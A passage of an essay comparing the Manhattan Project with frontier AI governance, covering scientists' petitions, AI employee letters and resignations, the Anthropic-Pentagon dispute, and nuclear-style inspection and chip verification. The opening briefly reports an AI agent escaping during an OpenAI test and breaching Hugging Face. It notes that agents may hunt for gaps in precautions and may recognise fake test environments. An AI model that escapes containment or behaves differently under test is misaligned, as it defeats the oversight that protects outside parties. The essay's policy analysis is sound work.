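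But Slotin's accident stayed in one room, and everyone there worked for the laboratory, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. The incident was more like Castle Bravo, whose fallout reached islanders and fishermen who had not agreed to the risk, although Castle Bravo did far more harm. An agent trying to complete a task may also look for gaps in the precautions, which the plutonium could not do.

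The equivalent of the quarter of a mile between operators and plutonium at Los Alamos would be to test agents on computers that are cut off from the outside world and have an off switch the agents cannot reach. But plutonium behaves the same way however far away its operator is, while an agent that seems safe without the internet may behave differently once it has access. Much of what agents do for customers requires that access. Companies can build imitations of the internet for their tests, though a good imitation is expensive and a capable agent may recognise a bad one.

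A company can also use an escape of this kind to check its estimate of the danger, but only if it wrote the estimate down before the tests began. Suppose it had put the chance of an escape at one in 10,000 per test, and an escape happened within the first 100 tests. If the estimate were right, the chance of that would have been only about 1 per cent, so the company should conclude that the estimate was probably far too low.

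## Resignations, petitions and the limits of scientists' influence

Physicists who thought the bomb too dangerous, whatever the calculations showed, could leave the project, advise the government or petition the president. Physicists tried all three before Hiroshima, without success. Several of the same people achieved much more after the war, when they could speak in public.

### Rotblat's departure

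Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, is the usual example for people who think AI researchers should resign. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* traces his departure to a dinner in March 1944, at which General Groves said the real aim of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled being shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. But he stayed another nine months. Shortly before his death in 2005, he told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave when he heard that the Alsos mission had found no large German bomb project.

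Army intelligence had a file on Rotblat that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily disproved it, because the agents had given dates for conversations that never took place. The head of security admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving the project. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. His colleagues therefore could not follow his example or argue with his reasons.

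Andrew Brown's biography, *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), describes the circumstances of Rotblat's resignation as "far more complicated" than his own account 40 years later, though "no less noble". James Chadwick, the head of the British team, saw advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool to revive nuclear physics there, and Rotblat did that work well. He resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima. His resignation was a private act of conscience, and nearly all his influence came from what he did in the following decades.

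### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The scientists who stayed in Chicago tried to change the government's plans from inside. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, June 1945) argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium ore would protect the United States for more than a few years. It said other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

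The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out using the bomb against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public agreed. It also argued that if international control was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for longer to start the race with a bigger lead.

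The report's forecast was good, but it came too late. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already recommended using it on Japan without warning. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives that the bomb might save. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds it unclear how much officials discussed the report, but concludes that neither the committee nor its scientific advisers seriously considered the report's ideas on international control.

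Szilard had meanwhile taken his arguments to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass them on to President Truman. Szilard then wrote a petition. Its first draft opposed any use of the bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In the final version, dated the day after the Trinity test, he argued that an attack was unjustified at least until the United States had published its terms in detail and given Japan a chance to surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed it.

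Many workers could not have signed Szilard's petition because they did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge, officers stopped it from circulating, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. Teller did not circulate it at Los Alamos, and decades later he said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it. But by then he had reasons to blame Oppenheimer, and when he refused, he wrote to Szilard presenting the refusal as his own view.

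Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

The petition might not have changed Truman's mind even if he had read it. On 26 July the Allies published their surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and the Japanese prime minister dismissed them. Truman could have decided that this met the petition's main condition, although the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb.

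Groves later searched for evidence that would let him punish Szilard, and wrote to Frederick Lindemann in Britain to ask whether Szilard had given away secrets. He found nothing he could use. The petition's less famous signatories had less protection. Most did not continue working on weapons, some because they could not get a security clearance and others because they objected to the work.

### What the scientists achieved after the war

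The scientists' clearest success came in 1946. The War Department had supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a large part in running atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the project's main sites formed associations, lobbied Congress and gave talks around the country. They supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act that August and put a civilian commission in charge.

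Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the Franck Report as part of this campaign. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors cut several passages with no technical content. One warned that a surprise attack might make other countries see the United States as "a nascent Germany", which is Wellerstein's reading of the crossed-out words. The public therefore first read the report without some of its sharpest political arguments.

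Civilian control was a limited victory for the scientists. The act kept strict secrecy, with a possible death penalty for the worst breaches, and Congress gave the military a formal channel for influencing the commission. The scientists also had much less say over the size of the programme than over who ran it, and under civilian management the American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to more than 20,000 in the early 1960s.

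They also founded lasting institutions. Members of Franck's committee formed the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which gave scientists a place to argue about nuclear policy in public. It began in Chicago in 1945, and Rabinowitch edited it until he died in 1973. In Britain, Rotblat helped set up the Atomic Scientists' Association, which sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around the country by train.

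After the Castle Bravo test in 1954, Rotblat explained the hydrogen bomb on BBC television and impressed the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A few months later he met a Japanese scientist who had analysed dust from the test that fell on a fishing boat. Rotblat worked out from the results that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, and he made this public despite official opposition. In 1955 he signed Russell and Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war, which led to the first Pugwash Conference in 1957.

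Pugwash let American and Soviet scientists discuss arms control when their governments were barely doing so. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. A Times Higher Education reviewer of *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), Brown's biography of Rotblat, was more doubtful. He wrote that when scientists try to play international politics, "it usually ends in tears", though he considered Rotblat one of the few exceptions.

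Scientists seem to have had the most influence when officials had not yet made up their minds. Before Hiroshima, they were trying to stop the use of a bomb that the government had nearly finished and fully intended to use. In 1946 Congress had to choose between two bills on atomic energy and wanted to hear from people who understood the subject. In the following decades, diplomats needed the same expertise to limit nuclear tests and missiles.

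### Letters from AI employees

People in AI began to protest publicly earlier in the technology's development. In June 2024, a year after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The website AI for Less Suffering lists the four commitments they wanted from companies:

- no agreements that stop people from criticising the company over risks
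- an anonymous way to report concerns
- freedom to raise them with regulators and the public
- no retaliation against those who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

California gave employees of the largest AI developers some legal protection for such reports in 2025. The companies did not adopt the full list.

The largest protest so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of several frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face incident. The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

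A copy of the list from that day, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison described the statement a few days later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's had signed.

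Unlike Szilard's petition, the statement had support from senior leaders. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman was also becoming more cautious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach had led OpenAI to pause its training, and that Altman said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development.

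The request drew so many signatures partly because it was modest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

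Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the wording far too soft. Soares objected to its opening claim that AI could bring a much better future but that this was not guaranteed. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was somewhat likely or almost certain to destroy civilisation, he argued, they would close it, and nobody would begin by praising its effect on commuting.

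La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* compares the statement with Szilard's petition and argues that asking for a brake was an internal betrayal in 1945 but is corporate marketing in 2026. This is too harsh on the employees, many of whom wrote that they were frightened. But a company gives up little by endorsing a request for the government to prepare tools that might one day slow everyone down. Its later actions, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in training, are better evidence of its sincerity. The government did not follow the companies' lead, and Trump rejected a slowdown that September.

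The physicists' example had little visible part in any of this. Neither *Pacing the Frontier* nor the 2024 letter mentions nuclear weapons. At least three of the 70 people who added public comments in July used nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the danger to a runaway chain reaction, and Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom. Alex Zhao of OpenAI cited the Manhattan Project as an example of people who feared that they would ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. Zhao expected competition with China to encourage similar risks, but did not mention that the physicists' calculations had reassured them. A Meta employee preferred the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a model.

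### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned on 8 September 2026. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he accused AI companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

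Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Rotblat had similarly discovered that the German threat had gone, but Coxon had no evidence as conclusive as the papers from Strasbourg. He based the reasons he gave Axios on the behaviour of current models and companies, not on the history of the bomb.

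Some of his former colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. It is hard to imagine one of Groves's division leaders publishing anything similar in 1945.

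OpenAI's employees either had less freedom or misused it, depending on whose account is right. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

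Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers disclosed. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but OpenAI had endorsed it, so the signature is unlikely to be the reason for the dismissal. The three also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. The messages could have that effect even if OpenAI was right about the rules, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

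The day before the dismissals became public, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026).

### How the two groups' positions differ

| | Atomic scientists before Hiroshima | AI employees, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | One government project | Several companies that compete for staff |
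| Secrecy | The Espionage Act and military security | Contracts and trade-secret law |
| Timing | Months or weeks before the first use in war | Years after the first products, but before superintelligence |
| Access to decision-makers | A few senior physicists advised officials, and the rest had to go through the Army | Chief executives sign some of the same letters, but only governments can bind every company |
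| Money at stake | A salary | A salary and shares that may be worth a fortune |

The largest difference between the atomic scientists and AI employees is secrecy. The first page of the Franck Report carried a warning that showing it to an unauthorised person was a crime. AI employees can usually say publicly that their work is too dangerous, as long as they do not reveal how it is done. But governments already hear many such warnings, so each new one has less effect than a public warning from Franck would have had in 1945.

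The timing is harder to compare because it depends on which AI event corresponds to Hiroshima. If it is the first release of a chatbot, AI employees have protested too late. If it is the first superintelligence, they have started much earlier than the physicists did, and the physicists' record in 1946 is a better guide than their record in 1945. Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* clearly have superintelligence in mind.

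Competition for staff gives AI employees a power that the physicists lacked. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days. The employees had far more leverage than the 70 signatories of Szilard's petition, but they used it to restore a chief executive, and many of them had shares whose value depended on the outcome. AI employees have never made a comparable threat over safety.

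Money also affects how much the public trusts someone who leaves. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer gained from raising the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI. Someone who gives up money to issue a warning probably believes it, but may still be wrong about the danger.

### Leaving or staying

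Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risk of AI seeking power, explained in November 2025 why he was leaving the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He still expected to do good at Anthropic by helping to shape Claude's character and values. He did not think taking the job meant endorsing everything the company did. He later signed *Pacing the Frontier* and included a link to his essay on restraining AI development.

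The general argument for staying is that somebody will shape these models, and it should be someone who takes the danger seriously. Insiders also see problems before the public does and can sometimes fix them directly. But a worried employee's skill helps the company move faster, and their presence reassures outsiders that the company is careful. People who depend on a company for their income and friendships may also find it harder to notice when they should object.

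Rotblat's career is weaker evidence for resigning than his admirers suppose. As he had expected, his departure did not slow the bomb. Szilard and Rabinowitch, who had stayed until the end of the war, also took part in the first Pugwash Conference, so scientists did not have to resign before Hiroshima to campaign effectively after it. Rotblat's later influence depended on his knowledge of physics and on decades of persistence. A researcher who leaves an AI company and then says nothing more will probably achieve little, as Rotblat had by the summer of 1945.

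AI researchers who leave can speak at once, whereas Rotblat could not tell his colleagues about Germany. His example would have been more valuable if he could have, since many of them had joined for the same reason. Coxon could make his case to his colleagues and everyone else on the day he resigned.

Oppenheimer's career is weak evidence for staying on as an adviser, because he had the most influence when he told officials what they already wanted to hear. His panel of four physicists advised against a demonstration of the bomb, which was the advice officials wanted. But the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before its use and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. After the war, Oppenheimer had no more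 success arguing for international control or against the hydrogen bomb.

But Carlsmith wants to affect the technology itself, and other insiders had more success with that than Oppenheimer had with policy. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, saw a single sentry guarding aircraft armed with American nuclear weapons at a base in Europe. He and an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory promoted electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use, and President Kennedy ordered their installation in 1962. An outsider could hardly have designed these locks, which made the weapons safer without reducing their number.

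The bomb's history therefore gives some support to safety researchers who stay to do specific technical work, but much less to those who stay in the hope of restraining their company later. The latter should at least be able to name a decision they have changed against their employer's wishes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Many people draw a bleaker lesson from Los Alamos, that builders lose control of a technology as soon as the state wants it. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested this. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million the year before, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act.

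Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the same uses. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in. They diagnosed the problem well, but an open letter could not solve it. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon announced that it would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained similar limits, but critics doubted this.

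Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Because Anthropic owned Claude, it could also refuse to sell it on the government's terms, though at considerable cost. The scientists of 1945 had nothing like these options. The government owned the bomb, so a physicist who objected could only withdraw his own labour.

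Anthropic kept control of its own product, at least for a time, but it could not control how the Pentagon used other companies' products. Thousands of Google employees had run into a similar limit in 2018, when they protested against Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and the Pentagon continued the work with other companies. A refusal works only if every capable supplier also refuses, which is why the letter was addressed to Anthropic's competitors.

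The government also has stronger powers than it used in February. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The state can therefore already stop a company from selling a model, but it has not yet forced a company to supply one for a use it rejects. If one company had a model far better than any other, officials would have a much stronger reason to try, and that company's position would be closer to that of the physicists at Los Alamos.

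### Researchers as arms controllers

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) propose a different role for scientists in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that AI researchers should help lead research on arms control for military AI, because diplomats do not yet understand the problems well enough to define them, let alone check whether a country is keeping an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which grew out of the wartime plutonium plant in Washington State.

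Fujimoto and Benz's best historical example is technical. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed equipment that could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

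They also cite experiments on how military AI might behave. In one, five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all tended to escalate, in a few cases to the point of using nuclear weapons. A later study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. A simulation is weak evidence about a real crisis, but only people who understand the models can design better tests.

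Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for relying on nuclear history. The risks are comparable in scale, rival superpowers have a long record of verifying nuclear agreements, and people in AI already know the basic ideas of deterrence. That familiarity makes the comparison easier to explain but no more likely to be right. Fujimoto and Benz accept that private companies lead AI development, that software is easier to hide than missiles, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They therefore suspect it is too early for formal limits, and suggest that countries start with smaller steps, such as telling one another about their military research.

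After 1945, scientists did well at bringing governments knowledge that the governments needed, though "lead" is probably too strong a word for this role. Physicists could build a detector that distinguished two missiles, but it was useful only because Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to let inspectors bring it to a missile base. AI researchers can start building comparable verification tools before any such agreement exists, and companies that endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* could pay them to do it.

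## Nuclear treaties and agencies as models for controlling AI

In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a government power company, asked Oppenheimer and several other consultants for a plan to control the bomb. The consultants did not think inspectors could stop countries from making bombs if each country ran its own uranium plants. Instead of relying mainly on inspectors, their report, which the committee completed in March, proposed taking the dangerous plants away from countries altogether.

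### What the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed

Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines (reactors can also turn thorium into bomb material) and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do research and run power stations under the authority's licence, using "denatured" fuel meant to be unusable in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that such fuel is impossible, though people believed in it at the time.

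International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. Where countries may enrich uranium for power stations, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant has to work out what it is for, but if only the authority may enrich uranium, any plant it does not run is a violation. The authority would also do its own weapons research, because inspectors who fell behind might not recognise a new threat. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large lead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

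An AI version would give an international body the largest data centres and forbid anyone else to train frontier models. This idea is known as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national Manhattan Project. It would make inspection easier in the same way, since any other large training run would be a violation whatever its purpose. But private companies had invested little in atomic energy by 1946, whereas some of the world's most valuable companies own today's data centres.

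### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls Baruch's plan revolutionary, but several of its main features were harder on the Soviet Union than the Acheson–Lilienthal report had been. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan.

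| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns them | Private firms can run them under the authority's supervision | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a late stage | The United States gives them up once controls are working | Their owner destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
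| Violations | No fixed punishment | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes its own violators, and the veto stays |

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. It could then have walked away with valuable intelligence and all its bombs.

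The fiercest dispute was over the veto. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council could block the council's decisions, and Baruch wanted to remove that right in atomic matters. In Summerscales (2026), *The Race to Nonproliferation*, the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis explains that the Soviets disliked Western inspectors and thought the council already favoured the United States. But, as Zaidi and Dafoe argue, the veto probably had little strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power was war, and countries could start one without a vote.

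Gromyko's plan was no more acceptable to Washington. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own, which it was. Historians think the Soviet government proposed the plan mainly as propaganda. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. The commission stopped work in 1949.

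### Whether any plan could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe studied this episode for lessons about AI, and they think international control would almost certainly have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin was already committed to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Even with goodwill, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to aim if they wanted to destroy the Soviet programme.

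American support for international control was weak too. Many officials saw little danger in an arms race they expected to win. General Groves called the contrast between Soviet and American industry an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation", and one American war plan assumed that the nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. Secretary of State James Byrnes took up international control only after finding that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. Baruch's team supported it only as long as the United States did not have to make substantial compromises.

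Scientists gave the plan prestige but less attention than it needed. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that in 1946 they spent far more energy on civilian control at home than on analysing American plans for international control. Their campaign for civilian control, which was their clearest political success, therefore took some effort away from international control, the cause Bohr and Franck had cared about most.

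Oppenheimer thought the Soviet refusal was essential to the explanation, but he also blamed his own government for working through the UN instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. The evidence about Stalin makes it doubtful that a direct approach would have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating. They admit that they studied a single case and had much better sources on the American side.

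Their more encouraging lesson is that a government with a monopoly on a powerful weapon officially proposed to give it up. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the experience of a terrible war, new international institutions and the scientists' campaign. AI has prompted a similar campaign but no comparable shock. Advocates of international control could reasonably prepare a detailed plan now, in case a disaster suddenly makes governments willing to listen.

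Advocates differ on how ambitious that plan should be. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, also calls for agreements that make it politically easier for countries to give up authority, but it describes the loss of such power in arms control as "largely symbolic". The loss was not symbolic for the Soviet Union, which would have revealed possible targets to the only country with atomic bombs.

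### How nuclear inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the weaker body that governments eventually accepted. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries nuclear technology if they used it peacefully. By then prospectors had found much more uranium than expected, so owning all the mines was no longer practical. The agency inspects nuclear material but lets its owners keep it.

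Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to report all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors audit each plant's records.

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material to check a plant's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Suppose a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so measurements alone cannot show that nothing is missing. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and check that the plant's layout matches its drawings.

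None of these measures detects a plant that a country has not declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the agency's original system repeatedly missed secret facilities. Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections, and its programme was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then created the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that makes it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

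Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems for detecting cheating on nuclear non-proliferation, American and Soviet missile limits, or nuclear test bans. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because he counts at most a few known attempts to cheat on each. A system that caught only half of all attempts would still have a one in eight chance of catching three out of three, and nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed.

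Catching a country that cheats on a nuclear treaty may not stop it from building a bomb. In 1992 inspectors discovered that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium, but the country still went on to test a bomb in 2006.

### OpenAI's proposal for an agency

In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called *Governance of Superintelligence*. They thought the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. An international authority could inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, restrict how widely they were deployed, and set the level of security around them. Weaker models would be exempt. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

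The IAEA has far less power than this. It publishes safety standards, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may operate, and the agency cannot order a country to close one. OpenAI's founders described an authority with more power than the IAEA but less than the one in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and they named it after the IAEA, which governments had been willing to accept.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to the agency. A direct copy for AI would require inspections in countries such as Brazil and Belgium but exempt the United States and China, where the leading developers are. That might slow the spread of dangerous models to more countries, but it would do little about the superintelligence discussed in OpenAI's post.

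Many countries without nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without frontier AI would probably ask for more than that treaty offered, because a modern economy may need advanced AI, whereas it does not need nuclear weapons. An agreement that offered them cheap use of approved models would be more attractive than one that only asked them not to build their own.

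### Counting chips

Under most proposals for an AI agency, inspectors would count chips, as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Very few factories can make the chips, and large data centres need so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find them.

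Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one is a separate object with its own serial number, so the inspector has no measurement error. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. A data centre ten times as large would require about the same number of checks if the same share were missing.

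A chip can also help to report its location. A trusted computer sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the computer. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Hendrycks and colleagues think several such measurements could establish which country a chip is in, and propose shutting down a chip that crosses a prohibited border. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from reply times.

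Inspectors who know where the chips are still can't tell what they are being used for. A reactor's fuel contains physical evidence of how the reactor has been used, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and to train a forbidden model the next. Baker relies on a method from the researcher Yonadav Shavit to solve this. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights during training. The company would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. The inspectors could then verify that the training had followed a rule without taking the weights off-site.

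Baker is hopeful, provided that governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing commercial secrets, and a limited inspection system that they could quickly expand. Nuclear inspections also grew in stages, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and from medium-range missiles to long-range ones. He argues that secrecy need not prevent inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost the same as or less than what countries already accept for nuclear inspections, or only slightly more.

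*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking whether countries are complying. One uses security features inside AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Using several methods is better than using one because a country would have to defeat them all. When the paper was published, however, engineers had yet to build or seriously test many of the devices.

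### Why chip controls miss copied weights

Inspectors check for missing plutonium by comparing the stock on hand with the amount expected from their records. If a thief takes 8 kilograms, the closing stock is 8 kilograms short. This method can't detect the copying of a model's weights, because the company still has the originals.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that no AI company could soon protect its weights from the best intelligence services. They would settle for security good enough to stop terrorists and ideological insiders, and for an international agreement not to publish the weights of models with expert skill in virology. If weights were stolen, chip controls would still limit how many copies the thief could run and whether the thief could train a better model, but they would help less once a single copy is dangerous.

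The amount of computing power that counts as dangerous also keeps falling. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, apart from improvements in design, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing requirement halved every year, a model that needed 100,000 chips now would need about 3,000 in five years. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses.

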